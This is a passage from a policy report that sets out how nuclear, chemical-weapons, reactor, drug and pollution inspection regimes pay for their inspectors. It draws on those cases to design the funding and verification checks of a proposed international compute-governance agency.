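In the EU, taxpayers pay for the regional inspectors. Article 174 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) puts safeguards spending in the operating budget, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023) assigns the cost of the latest rules to an existing budget line for nuclear safeguards. Countries without reactors contribute to that budget too. As with IAEA dues, a plant that needs more inspections doesn't pay more for the inspectors.

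The operators' share is harder to estimate. Before revising its rules, the Commission consulted 85 operators and 23 national authorities, and an evaluation finished in 2022 concluded that the system was efficient. The Commission then chose not to carry out an impact assessment, which would normally include an estimate of operators' costs. It described the benefits as significant but intangible, since the aim is to prevent unlikely events with very serious consequences. The revised rules took effect in July 2025 without a published estimate of their cost to operators.

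Argentina and Brazil split the cost of a shared inspectorate, ABACC, equally. The two governments founded it in 1991, after years of suspicion about each other's nuclear programmes. It applies the Common System of Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC, 2025). Each country's inspectors visit the other's sites. The national nuclear bodies lend many of these inspectors, so ABACC's budget understates what the two countries spend.

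ABACC, which Brazil and Argentina fund jointly, is the closest nuclear precedent for the MIRI draft's even split of costs between the United States and China. It shows that two rivals can share an inspectorate for decades. However, the IAEA also inspects Brazil and Argentina, so if either stopped paying ABACC, the other would still have inspectors it could rely on. The MIRI draft has no second international inspectorate.

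Japan also carries out national inspections alongside the IAEA's. At Rokkasho, a plant designed to separate plutonium from used fuel, the Japanese authorities and the IAEA share an on-site laboratory. One laboratory costs less than two, and having it on site avoids shipping every sample abroad. But sharing works only if the IAEA can confirm for itself that nobody has switched a sample or changed a result.

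Other governments recover part of the national cost from industry. Finland and Sweden charge nuclear operators for much of their regulators' supervision. A Finnish operator pays for its own record-keeping and part of its regulator's costs, while the EU budget covers the Commission's inspectors.

The United Kingdom had to estimate the cost of a complete national safeguards system when it left Euratom. A UK government (2018) impact assessment from July estimated that matching Euratom's coverage would cost £12.7 million to set up and £9.1 million a year to run, with a net cost of £32 million over ten years. The final UK government (2018) assessment, signed in November, put the net cost at £63 million, with a range of £53 million to £74 million. The estimate almost doubled in under five months even though the sites already existed and inspectors had been visiting them for decades, so a first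 estimate for compute verification would deserve even less confidence.

At an assumed €1.15 to the pound, £9.1 million is about €10.5 million, or 6% of what the IAEA's members owe for safeguards worldwide in 2026. The comparison is rough because the British figure is a forecast in 2017 prices and Britain has an unusually large stock of civil plutonium, but it shows that national systems can add a good deal to the total cost of safeguards.

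Some poorer states cannot easily run such a system, and the IAEA uses part of its resources to help them. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* describes training for national authorities and a new round of COMPASS, an IAEA programme that helps them carry out safeguards. A compute agency might have to do the same for countries that host data centres but have no officials who know how to register chips.

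### What the arrangement encourages

Leaving costs on the national side keeps the international budget small, which makes it easier for governments to approve. It also avoids the waste of paying inspectors to duplicate records, since an operator already has to know how much uranium it holds to run its plant and satisfy its customers. The model agreement requires the IAEA to avoid unnecessary duplication of the state's work and to take account of how well the national system performs.

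The drawback is that nobody sees the full cost. A finance ministry can look up its exact IAEA dues, but its operators' record-keeping costs are scattered across company accounts. Governments may then choose an expensive method because most of its cost falls outside the budget they are debating. Suppose one method costs the agency €10 million and operators €40 million, while another costs the agency €20 million and operators €10 million. The second saves €20 million overall, but a member that wants zero growth in the agency's budget will prefer the first.

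Operators gain from designing sites that are easy to inspect, because they lose less working time to each visit. Planning a cable route or a camera's line of sight is much cheaper before the concrete is poured. But operators don't pay the inspectors' salaries. If a layout saves a company €50,000 a year but costs the agency an extra €100,000 in inspection time, the company still has a reason to choose it.

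The EU deals with this by requiring information while the design can still change. In writing the requirement, the Commission drew on the experience of Finland and Belgium, which had already tried building safeguards into the design of new plants. Early notice lets inspectors object before a change becomes expensive, though it doesn't force a company to choose the layout that is cheapest overall.

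Fixed costs are also harder on small sites, since a laboratory with a few kilograms of uranium may need much of the same paperwork as a factory. The EU therefore bases its requirements partly on the effective kilogram, a unit that reflects how useful the material would be for a weapon. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to at least 1%, the formula multiplies the weight by the square of the enrichment, so a kilogram enriched to 4% counts as 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.0016 effective kilograms. A site would reach one effective kilogram with 625 kg of uranium at 4% enrichment, or about 1.2 kg at 90%. Sites at or below one effective kilogram qualify for simpler requirements.

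A compute treaty could similarly weight chips by performance. This would help owners of small clusters, who would be subject to inspection under the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100s. It would also give companies a reason to split a large installation into several small ones, so the agency would have to count sites as one if they had the same owner or fast connections between them.

The agency must pay for any additional measurements it requests, so an operator cannot refuse them because of the expense. But when the agency is short of cash, as the IAEA was in the summer of 2026, its managers have a reason to request fewer, even though these are the checks most likely to expose a false record. A compute agency could fund these measurements from a separate reserve that managers may not spend on anything else.

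### Checking data that the inspected side paid for

An operator that is cheating could mislead an inspector who relies on its scales, records and staff. Under the model agreement, the IAEA starts from the operator's and the state's accounts, but to guard against this risk it must verify them with independent measurements and observations.

Inspectors can measure a random sample of containers instead of all of them. Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers and the operator has falsified the contents of 50. If inspectors choose 60 at random, the chance that they miss all the false ones is 950/1,000 × 949/999 × 948/998 and so on for 60 terms, or about 4%. They have a 96% chance of picking at least one false container while measuring only 6% of the store. The operator can keep paying for the other 940 measurements without gaining much chance to cheat, as long as it cannot predict which containers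 the inspectors will choose.

If only five containers are false, the same sample has a 27% chance of including at least one. Inspectors need larger samples where a few items would be enough for a weapon, so the model agreement concentrates checks on the material closest to weapons use.

Independent measurement becomes expensive when the instrument is very large or built into the plant, because the agency cannot bring its own. Inspectors may then have to use the operator's equipment and authenticate it, which means confirming that its readings are genuine. They can test the instrument with a reference sample whose contents only they know. They can also put electronics in a sealed box near the sensor to sign each reading digitally with a key that the operator never holds. Any later change to a reading invalidates its signature.

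Seals reduce the need to repeat measurements. Inspectors measure a container's contents, attach a seal with a unique identity and record it. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they can usually accept the earlier measurement. A seal is usually too weak to keep anyone out, but nobody should be able to open and replace it without leaving signs. The IAEA must control and inspect the seals itself, because a seal that the operator could copy would be worthless.

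These methods let one side pay for equipment while the other controls the evidence it produces, but they have gaps. A seal cannot reveal that a container held the wrong material when inspectors closed it. A signed reading proves only which sensor it came from, and someone may have placed a dummy in front of that sensor. The agency therefore has to combine methods and employ enough engineers to notice when an operator's explanation doesn't make sense.

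### The same division at a chip factory

A factory that makes advanced chips already tracks silicon wafers through production to find faults and bill customers. Under a rule like paragraph 15, the company would pay to turn those records into declarations. A national authority would check the declarations and cover its costs with taxes or an operator fee. The agency would pay its inspectors and supply the cameras at the loading dock and the seals on outgoing crates.

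Scrap would be the weak point in the accounts. Each wafer holds many chips, some of which fail testing, and an outsider cannot easily tell how many should fail. Suppose a factory processes 1,000 wafers with 60 chips each. If 75% of the 60,000 chips work but the factory declares only 70%, it reports 42,000 good chips instead of 45,000 and can hide the other 3,000 among the rejects. If each matches an H100, that is enough for 176 clusters just above the MIRI draft's threshold.

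Inspectors would therefore want to test a random sample of the rejects and watch the company destroy the rest. Under the model agreement's rule, the agency would pay for the additional tests. The company would probably own the test machines, since duplicating them for occasional visits would be wasteful. To authenticate a machine, inspectors could mix in chips they know to be good or faulty and see whether it sorts them correctly.

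Another check would cost the agency very little. Nuclear accounting compares what one site records as shipped with what the next records as received, and the model agreement requires national systems to have procedures for reviewing the differences. A chip factory and the plant that packages its chips could report their counts separately, each at its own expense, and the agency would send inspectors where the counts disagreed. The check works less well when one company runs both plants, as TSMC often does.

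Compensation for lost production would be harder to settle. While inspectors use a test machine, the company cannot use it for customers' chips. Paragraph 15 covers expenses and doesn't mention lost sales, while the EU's rule excludes profit from reimbursement. If a compute treaty compensated companies for lost sales, a few long inspections of a busy factory could use up much of the agency's budget, but without compensation chip companies would have a strong reason to lobby for fewer visits. Negotiators could require each factory to provide a fixed number of free machine hours a year and set a rate in advance for any more that inspectors need.

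Existing factories would also need cameras and sealed storage. Designers can leave room for these in a new factory, but adding them to a working clean room may mean stopping production and keeping dust away from the wafers. Under paragraph 15, the company could recover those costs only if the agency had agreed beforehand to pay them. A compute treaty would have to settle who pays before inspections began, because almost every factory on its first list would already be running.

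## Chemical weapons inspections: dues and charges on possessor states

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they hold. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out inspections. It has 193 member states and a 2026 budget of about €83 million, less than a fifth of the IAEA's. Under the Convention, a country that has chemical weapons pays for the inspections those weapons require, a method that the IAEA's members largely avoided in 1971. General dues fund inspections of ordinary chemical plants.

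The charges on possessor states brought in less money as those states destroyed their weapons. By 2026 the OPCW depended mainly on dues, and it ran short of cash when the United States paid only a small part of its share.

### Two payment rules in one treaty

Under Article IV of the Convention, each member "shall meet the costs of destruction of chemical weapons it is obliged to destroy". It must also pay for the OPCW to check their storage and destruction. Article V applies the same rule to factories that made the weapons.

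Under the Convention, the 41-member Executive Council can excuse a possessor from paying for verification. It can also reduce the OPCW's role where two countries already check each other under an adequate agreement of their own. General dues then cover the checks the OPCW still makes. The United States and the Soviet Union signed such an agreement in 1990, but it never came into force, so the OPCW had to carry out full verification.

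A compute agency could likewise save money by relying on part of the separate American and Chinese checks in the MIRI draft. The other members would then have to trust what the two countries reported about each other.

Article VI covers commercial plants because companies use many chemicals that could also go into weapons. Ink makers, for example, use thiodiglycol, which is one chemical step away from mustard gas. OPCW members pay for these inspections through dues based on the UN scale, adjusted for slight differences in membership. The host country arranges the inspectors' transport, rooms and meals, and the OPCW reimburses it. The company provides staff time and records, as a nuclear operator does, but is not billed for the inspectors.

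The difference in treatment makes sense because the plants are legal and the weapons are not. Billing countries for plant inspections would penalise those with large chemical industries for lawful business. Billing for weapons inspections also put most of the cost on the heavily armed states, since the United States and Russia held more than 90% of the chemical weapons that members declared. Without that charge, countries that had never owned a chemical weapon would have helped pay to supervise the disposal of the American and Russian arsenals. A similar charge at the IAEA would have largely spared the heavily armed states.

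An approved data centre is more like a chemical plant than a store of nerve gas, because its owner may lawfully keep running it. Chips that an agreement requires their owner to destroy are more like the nerve gas. A compute treaty that copied the Convention would therefore fund routine data centre inspections from dues and charge states for supervising the removal of their banned chips.

Under the Convention, dues normally cover the cost of a challenge inspection, but if a member abuses its right to request one, the Council must consider making it pay part of the bill. A similar rule in a compute treaty could discourage requests meant only to harass a rival. It would need to protect members whose suspicions were reasonable but wrong, or states would be reluctant to request inspections.

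### How the billing worked

Eight countries have declared chemical weapons under the Convention: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea, Syria and the United States. When a plant was destroying weapons, the OPCW usually kept inspectors there throughout. It paid their costs and then billed the country for them.

This meant the OPCW was in effect lending money to the countries it inspected. Suppose six inspectors stay at a plant all year and each costs €1,000 per day. The yearly bill is €2.19 million. If the country takes six months to pay each invoice, the OPCW is always about €1.1 million short, even though it eventually gets everything it is owed.

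The OPCW also had to estimate its income in advance, because its budget included expected reimbursements. If technical problems delayed the opening of a destruction plant by a year, the OPCW had no inspections there to invoice. It saved the inspectors' travel costs but still had to pay the salaries of staff it had hired for the job. In 2002 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, found that the OPCW had been overestimating its income from both dues and reimbursements and had carried out fewer inspections than planned as a result.

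The OPCW's income from reimbursements later fell as possessor states finished destroying their declared weapons, because the inspections they were paying for also ended. Albania finished in 2007, South Korea and India by 2009, Russia in 2017 and the United States in July 2023.

Savings on inspections did not fully offset the lost reimbursements, because an inspectorate cannot cut staff as quickly as its billable work declines. Suppose an agency employs 100 inspectors at €150,000 each a year, and 60 of them work at destruction plants. Reimbursements for those 60 bring in €9 million a year. When the last plant closes, the agency could dismiss all 60, but then it would have too few experts if someone found more weapons. Keeping 20 would add €3 million a year to the cost that dues must cover. Members that want a frozen budget would probably tell the agency to cut something else.

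A charge for supervising the removal of banned chips would run out in the same way. It would suit temporary staff and rented equipment, but permanent inspectors would need funding from dues. A yearly charge on working data centres would last longer, because they would need inspecting every year.

### The cash crisis of 2026

In October 2026, the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, warned that the organisation had received less than 65% of the year's dues, although more than three-quarters of the year had passed, according to the Russian news site Life.ru (*ОЗХО приостановит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов на €20 млн*). Staff were drawing up emergency financial plans instead of doing their normal work.

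Some money arrived over the next few weeks, but not enough. On 23 November Dallafior told the OPCW's annual conference that members still owed about €20 million for 2026, a quarter of the budget, according to the Russian state agency TASS (*OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1*). *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch 2026, Reuters) gives the same proportion and attributes the shortfall largely to the United States.

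The American share for 2026 was €17 million, and the United States had paid only 20% of it by October, the weapons expert Gregory Koblentz told Reuters in a report carried by The Times of Israel. That left €13.6 million unpaid. If no more had arrived by late November, the United States accounted for about two-thirds of the €20 million gap and other members for the remaining €6.4 million. Prime's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), a Russian summary of a Washington Post report, also says the United States paid about 20%. It puts the American dues at about $90 million, but that is roughly the OPCW's whole budget.

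The OPCW had already spent its €8 million reserve, which was equal to about five weeks of normal spending, slightly more than the one month proposed for the IAEA's reserve. Its experience suggests that a reserve of this size can cover a late payment, but not the shortfall when a large contributor withholds most of its dues for the year.

Dallafior told every division to pause operational activities from 1 December and review its plans for 2027. The pause would include training for member states and deployments to Syria, even where donors paid part of the cost. She also said, as quoted in Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января*, that unless the missing dues arrived very soon, the OPCW would suspend its planned operations from 1 January to meet its financial obligations.

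An inspectorate cannot easily stop paying salaries or rent, so it cuts travel, security and equipment first. Inspectors need all three, so it could keep most of its staff and still be unable to inspect much. The Egyptian outlet El Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027.. اعرف السبب* lists inspections, the Syria mission and investigations in Ukraine among the work at risk, along with the OPCW's ability to respond to a new emergency in a country such as Sudan.

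The US State Department told the Washington Post in October that it supported the OPCW's mission and continually assessed whether the organisation spent American taxpayers' money responsibly. The department wanted the OPCW to achieve as much as possible within its budget, according to Prime. The US embassy in The Hague did not immediately reply to Reuters in November.

In October 2025 the United States supported a budget with zero nominal growth for 2026 and 2027, as its *Statement at the One Hundred and Tenth Session of the Executive Council* records. That support makes a complaint about efficiency less persuasive, because the United States was not withholding its share of an increase it had voted against. Nothing in its reply suggests that it was punishing the OPCW for a particular finding, but it does treat payment of compulsory dues as dependent on its own judgment of how well the OPCW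 performs.

The OPCW has the same two-year voting rule as the IAEA, so the American arrears carried no immediate penalty. The damage from similar arrears at a compute agency would depend on how members divided the agency's costs. The table below is based on the United States paying 20% of its dues in each case.

| Agency | US dues | Amount missing | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW, 2026 | €17 million | €13.6 million | 16% |
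| Compute agency on the IAEA's scale, with an assumed $200 million budget | $50 million | $40 million | 20% |
| Compute agency under the MIRI draft's even split, with the same budget | $100 million | $80 million | 40% |

The OPCW planned to suspend operations when a quarter of its money was missing. A compute agency that divided its costs evenly between two governments could lose half its money if one of them didn't pay.

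### Who paid in Syria

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened military strikes. As a possessor, it should have paid for destruction and verification. It told the OPCW that it could not pay because it was in a civil war.

In its decision of 27 September 2013, which set out how Syria would disarm, the Executive Council instead asked other members for voluntary contributions. The decision still requires the secretariat to report on Syria every month, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Donors put about €50 million into a trust fund for destruction, and a separate fund helped pay for the inspectors' mission. Other help came in kind. Danish and Norwegian ships carried the chemicals out of Syria, and the United States neutralised the most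 dangerous ones aboard one of its own ships.

Syria had not declared all of its chemical weapons, and its president, Bashar al-Assad, went on using them until rebels overthrew him in December 2024. In May 2026, OPCW inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of munitions he had hidden, according to Koblentz in Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*. Destruction resumed in August for the first time since 2014. Syria destroyed 42 munitions that month, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

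Donors are again paying much of the bill. The UK has given £3.5 million to the OPCW's Syria trust fund since Assad fell. In November 2026 Germany gave the OPCW €1.4 million and Spain gave €350,000, but El Balad notes that both gifts went to trust funds for specific purposes, such as Syria and training. The OPCW could not use them to cover the shortfall in its general budget, and together they equaled less than a tenth of that shortfall.

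Syria's new government appears to contribute mainly labour, access and information. Syrian teams search for weapons alongside the inspectors, and the government has handed over more than 100,000 documents. Dallafior described the mission's deployments as only partly funded by donors, so the OPCW's ordinary budget also supports them. Missing American dues could therefore halt work in Syria that other countries had already given money for.

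Syria was an extreme case, but other possessors had help too. The United States paid to destroy Albania's small stockpile and spent about $1 billion on a destruction plant at Shchuchye in Russia. The possessors were still legally responsible for the cost, but the United States paid because it wanted the weapons gone, and waiting for Albania or Russia to find the money would have delayed their destruction.

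### When to charge the inspected state

The main argument for charging possessors is fairness. Their weapons create the need for inspection, and the charge lets other countries join the Convention without paying to clean up someone else's arsenal. It also gives possessors a reason to finish destroying their weapons sooner, because they pay for inspectors every year until they do.

That incentive was probably weak in practice. Both the United States and Russia missed the Convention's final deadline of 2012, the United States by eleven years. Destroying the American stockpile cost tens of billions of dollars, so a few million a year for inspectors would hardly have affected the schedule.

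The main objection is that charging a country for inspections rewards it for hiding weapons. Suppose declaring a secret store would cost a country €2 million in inspection charges, while hiding it carries a 10% chance of discovery. A government that cares only about money will declare the store if the penalty for being caught exceeds €20 million, because a 10% chance of losing €20 million costs €2 million on average. If the chance of discovery is 80%, a penalty of just over €2.5 million is enough.

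Large data centres are hard to hide, so charging for their inspection should not discourage many governments from declaring them. Clusters just above the MIRI draft's threshold are much easier to hide, and even a modest yearly charge could lead some governments to leave them off the register.

Assad hid weapons even though foreign donors were paying for their destruction, so he presumably wanted to keep them, and his concealment does not show that charges discourage declaration. Charges are more likely to discourage it under the present government, which is looking for weapons it did not make. If each new discovery led to another invoice, Syrian officials would have a reason to search less carefully.

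A compute treaty could reduce this problem by waiving the charge for chips that a government reports voluntarily and imposing it in full for chips that inspectors find. The Convention already lets its Executive Council excuse a possessor from verification costs, but a rule written into the treaty would be more useful because a government would know the charge before deciding whether to report its chips.

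Inspectors should not have to wait for a state to pay its charges. A state that has broken an agreement may be poor, at war or unwilling to cooperate, which is also when inspection is most urgent. The agency would need to pay for the inspection from dues or a reserve and recover the cost afterwards if it could. On the assumed $200 million budget, a reserve proportional to the OPCW's would be about $19 million. The OPCW's reserve ran out within a year, even without a sudden demand for new inspections, so a compute agency would need a larger one.

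## Fees paid by inspected companies: reactors, medicines, audits and ratings

The OPCW billed governments for its inspections, but national regulators often bill companies directly. Some have done so for decades, long enough for researchers to study whether companies that pay for their own inspections get more lenient results.

The answer depends on who pays, who chooses the inspector, who sets the fee and who, if anyone, can stop the money. A company can do one of these without the others. Owners of American nuclear reactors pay for their inspectors but cannot choose them, negotiate the fee or cut off the funds. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat paid the auditors who measured their pollution and could do all three.

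### How the NRC recovers its costs

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects civilian reactors. By law it must recover roughly its whole budget from the companies it oversees, apart from some work that Congress has excluded. *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets the latest charges, which took effect on 17 August, six weeks before the end of the financial year they cover.

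Congress gave the NRC $971.5 million for that year. Taxpayers cover $152.6 million of it, mostly for work with no obvious customer, such as general homeland security, and for discounts to small businesses and nonprofit colleges. Companies pay about $818.8 million, or 84% of the budget.

The NRC expects to collect $188.2 million of this through hourly charges for work on a particular company's case, such as an inspection or a licence review. At $337 an hour, a 200-hour inspection costs the company $67,400. About $154 of the hourly rate pays the staff who do the work, and the other $183 covers supporting programmes and the agency's general running costs. Companies that want to build advanced reactors pay $154 an hour, because Congress decided in 2024 that taxpayers should cover the rest.

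Annual fees bring in the remaining $630.6 million. They cover work that the NRC cannot bill to one company, such as safety research. The NRC first works out the cost of overseeing each class of licensee, then subtracts what it expects to earn from that class in hourly charges, and divides what is left among the members of the class. For reactors the sum looks like this:

| Step | Amount for 2026 |
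|---|---|
| Cost of overseeing reactors | $682.4 million |
| Less expected hourly charges | −$158.6 million |
| Share of waste and transport work, and billing adjustments | +$3.8 million |
| Total to collect in annual fees | $527.6 million |
| Fee for each of 95 reactors | $5.554 million |

Other classes pay very different amounts. A plant that makes fuel from highly enriched uranium owes $5.827 million a year, slightly more than a reactor does, while a company that uses radioactive sources to photograph the inside of metal parts owes $34,300. A compute agency could likewise put chip factories and small clusters in separate classes, so that the owner of a few dozen processors would not have to pay for inspections at TSMC.

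### Why the remaining companies pay more

The annual fee for a reactor rose by $235,000, or 4.4%, in 2026. Part of the increase came from a $13.5 million rise in the cost of overseeing reactors, and part from a $15.5 million drop in expected hourly charges to reactor companies.

Hourly charges fell partly because the NRC had finished reviewing NuScale's small reactor design and partly because it had become much quicker at renewing licences. Its budget did not shrink by the same amount, so the NRC recovered the difference through the annual fee, and every reactor owner paid a share, including those with nothing to renew.

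Fees also depend on how many companies are left to pay them. The Palisades plant in Michigan reopened, raising the number of reactors from 94 to 95. If it had stayed closed and the same total fees had been split among the other 94, each would have owed about $5.61 million, or $59,000 more.

Closures raise the fee for the remaining reactors. If ten of the 95 reactors shut and the NRC still had to collect $527.6 million, the fee for each of the other 85 would rise by 12%, to $6.21 million. The NRC would spend less on inspections, but with an assumed saving of $2 million for each closed reactor, the fee would still rise to $5.97 million, because research and computer systems cost much the same for 85 reactors as for 95.

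The hourly rate rose in a similar way, from $318 to $337. The NRC lost the equivalent of 121 full-time technical staff, mainly through resignations, while its general running costs hardly changed. It therefore had to spread those costs over fewer billable hours.

The problem would be worse for compute, because a cloud company can build its next data centre in a country outside the agreement, while a reactor owner cannot move a reactor abroad. Suppose 100 equal sites shared the assumed budget of $200 million, at $2 million each. If 20 left and costs stayed the same, the other 80 would owe $2.5 million each, which would give them a stronger reason to leave. A treaty could limit this by denying chips to countries outside it, or by having governments cover the lost fees when sites close.

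A reactor owner gets little leverage from paying. Congress sets the NRC's budget before the NRC calculates the fees, and an owner that disputes its bill doesn't get fewer inspections. But the NRC has a stake in the industry's size. If many reactors closed, it would have to defend steep fee increases to the remaining companies, which could make its managers more reluctant to order a closure. The fee rule contains no evidence of such reluctance.

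In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set fixed deadlines for its decisions and to enforce them by capping the hourly fees it could charge. The 2026 rule introduces the caps. Once a review reaches its cap, the NRC cannot bill the applicant for more hours, even if its engineers still have questions. Annual fees cover whatever hourly charges do not, so other companies would presumably pay for any overrun. The caps protect applicants from an agency that might otherwise earn more by working slowly, but they also give the NRC a financial reason to end a review before its questions are answered.

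### What drug companies negotiate

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, has worked with deadlines tied to fees since 1992, when Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA). The act lets the FDA charge drug companies and spend the money on reviewing their applications. The FDA hired more reviewers, and the average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) puts the current median approval time at 12 months for ordinary applications and 8 months for urgent ones. The Chamber is a business lobby and credits the fees for the whole improvement, but nobody seriously disputes that reviews became much quicker.

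A company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug. In BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*, the policy consultant Steven Grossman says the money pays for reviewers and timely reviews but "does not buy yes". Companies also can't choose their reviewers.

Drug companies have a say in what the FDA promises in return for their fees. The law authorizing the fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA and the industry negotiate the fees and the FDA's performance goals, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains. By 2008 the FDA was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. Missing a deadline was not illegal, but a poor record would have weakened the FDA's position in the next negotiation.

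The current law runs out on 30 September 2027, and the talks on its replacement show how much access payers get. The FDA and the industry held 127 negotiating sessions before agreeing on a text, according to Orelli (2026), in *BIO 2026*. Patient and consumer groups had their own series of consultations. At the seventh, a half-hour meeting on 20 May 2026, officials confirmed that negotiations with the industry were over (FDA, 2026). At a meeting a month earlier, these groups had raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data. The FDA replied that most of the changes refined existing practice, according to its minutes.

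Much of the agenda was technical, so the number of meetings doesn't prove that the industry got its way. The log in FDA's *PDUFA VIII* lists many sessions on computer modelling of drug doses and on timetables for approving factory changes. But the companies clearly changed the outcome on at least one question of money. The FDA wanted fees to encourage companies to test drugs in the country. An early version would have charged a company $10 million for running its first human trials abroad, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). By April 2026 the penalty had become a $2 million discount for companies that ran those trials in the United States.

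Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes a plan to halve the application fee for any company that includes data from at least one early trial based in the United States and started after 1 October 2027. The plan would also restrict a fee waiver for small businesses to American ones. Both changes favour companies that invest in the regulator's home country. If the United States alone set the fees for a compute agency, Chinese operators would have reason to expect a similar disadvantage.

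Companies also use the talks to press for fewer rejections. The Chamber complains that the FDA too often rejects applications it later approves, and supports an outside assessment of how the agency makes its first decision. The criticism may be fair, since a pointless delay keeps patients from a useful drug. It is also an example of fee payers influencing the rules the agency uses to make decisions without asking for any particular decision.

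The FDA published the proposals on 14 August, held a public meeting on 16 September and took comments until 16 October. Congress still has to pass them. After the November midterm elections, a senior FDA official said the results were unlikely to affect renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

No single company can cut off the FDA's fee income, but Congress can by letting the law that authorises the fees lapse. The Chamber warns that a lapse would slow reviews, and every five years the FDA needs a deal that the industry will support in Congress. The fees are allowed to supplement tax funding from Congress but not to replace it, which at least prevents legislators from leaving the companies to fund the whole programme.

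### Whether deadlines made medicines less safe

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) looked for harm by checking when the FDA approved each drug. Approvals bunched in the two months before the review deadline. Compared with similar drugs approved at other times, drugs approved in those two months had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning.

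Few drugs are withdrawn for safety reasons, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals runs from 1.3 to 27.8, which is consistent with anything from a slightly higher risk to a far higher one. FDA staff replied that the data contained errors. The researchers made corrections and kept their conclusion, and Carpenter found the same pattern with other colleagues in 2012.

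The more likely of two explanations is that some reviewers with unanswered questions approved a drug because time was running out. The other, more innocent explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so they reach the deadline more often and also cause more trouble afterwards. But in that case the most difficult drugs should be those that the FDA approved after the deadline, and the comparison group included late approvals.

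Other research supports the fee programme as a whole. *Industry Funding of the FDA* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2005) found that approval times fell faster after the fees began, with no significant change in the share of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Its extreme upper limit for the harm from drugs later withdrawn was about 56,000 years, so the estimated net gain was at least 84,000 years.

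This estimate leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings, and because withdrawals are rare, finding no significant change in them is weak evidence of safety. Still, the two sets of findings are compatible. Extra reviewers could have made most decisions faster without making them worse, while the deadline damaged the few that were still unfinished when it arrived. Congress could have paid for the same reviewers out of taxes and imposed the same deadline without charging companies. The harm that Carpenter and colleagues found is therefore mainly evidence about the terms attached to a fee, rather than about the effect of companies paying it.

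A sensible remedy is to let the deadline move when there is a good reason. The proposed renewal, for example, would let the FDA extend its deadline once, by three months, if an inspection finds problems at a drug factory.

Operators would want deadlines from a compute agency too, especially if they had to keep chips switched off until inspectors finished. Suppose the agency promised to clear each new data centre within 60 days, and on day 58 an inspector still could not explain the site's power records. If missing the target put the agency's next budget at risk, the inspector's manager would be tempted to clear the site. A deadline does less damage if the operator can complain when the agency misses it but does not get clearance by default.

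### The Gujarat audit experiment

American regulators assign their own staff to inspections. In Gujarat, the High Court ordered a scheme in 1996 under which factories with high pollution potential hired private auditors instead. An auditor visited three times a year, measured the plant's air and water pollution and sent a report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The factory chose the auditor, negotiated the price and paid it, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client.

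*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on a two-year trial of a different system. The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put 233 plants under the new rules and left 240 under the old ones, so the two groups should have been alike at the start, and later differences between them can be attributed to the rules.

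For the 233 plants, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a factory could no longer shop for a lenient one.
- Auditors received their pay from a central pool, at a fixed rate high enough to cover a proper set of measurements.
- Independent technical teams returned to a random 20% of the measurements soon afterwards and repeated them, without warning the auditor.
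- In the second year auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was breaking the limit. Many of them were also auditing plants that still paid them directly, and they kept writing flattering reports for those plants. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be due to the new system having more honest auditors.

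Plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the usual differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters. Unreliable reports had made these plants hard for the regulator to find, and they had the most to fear once it could trust the reports.

The experiment tested central payment only as part of a package, so it cannot show that inspected companies should never pay their inspectors. The fall in false reports could have come from the lottery, the higher fee, the repeat measurements or the bonus for accuracy. The same goes for the fall in pollution, which followed from the more accurate reports.

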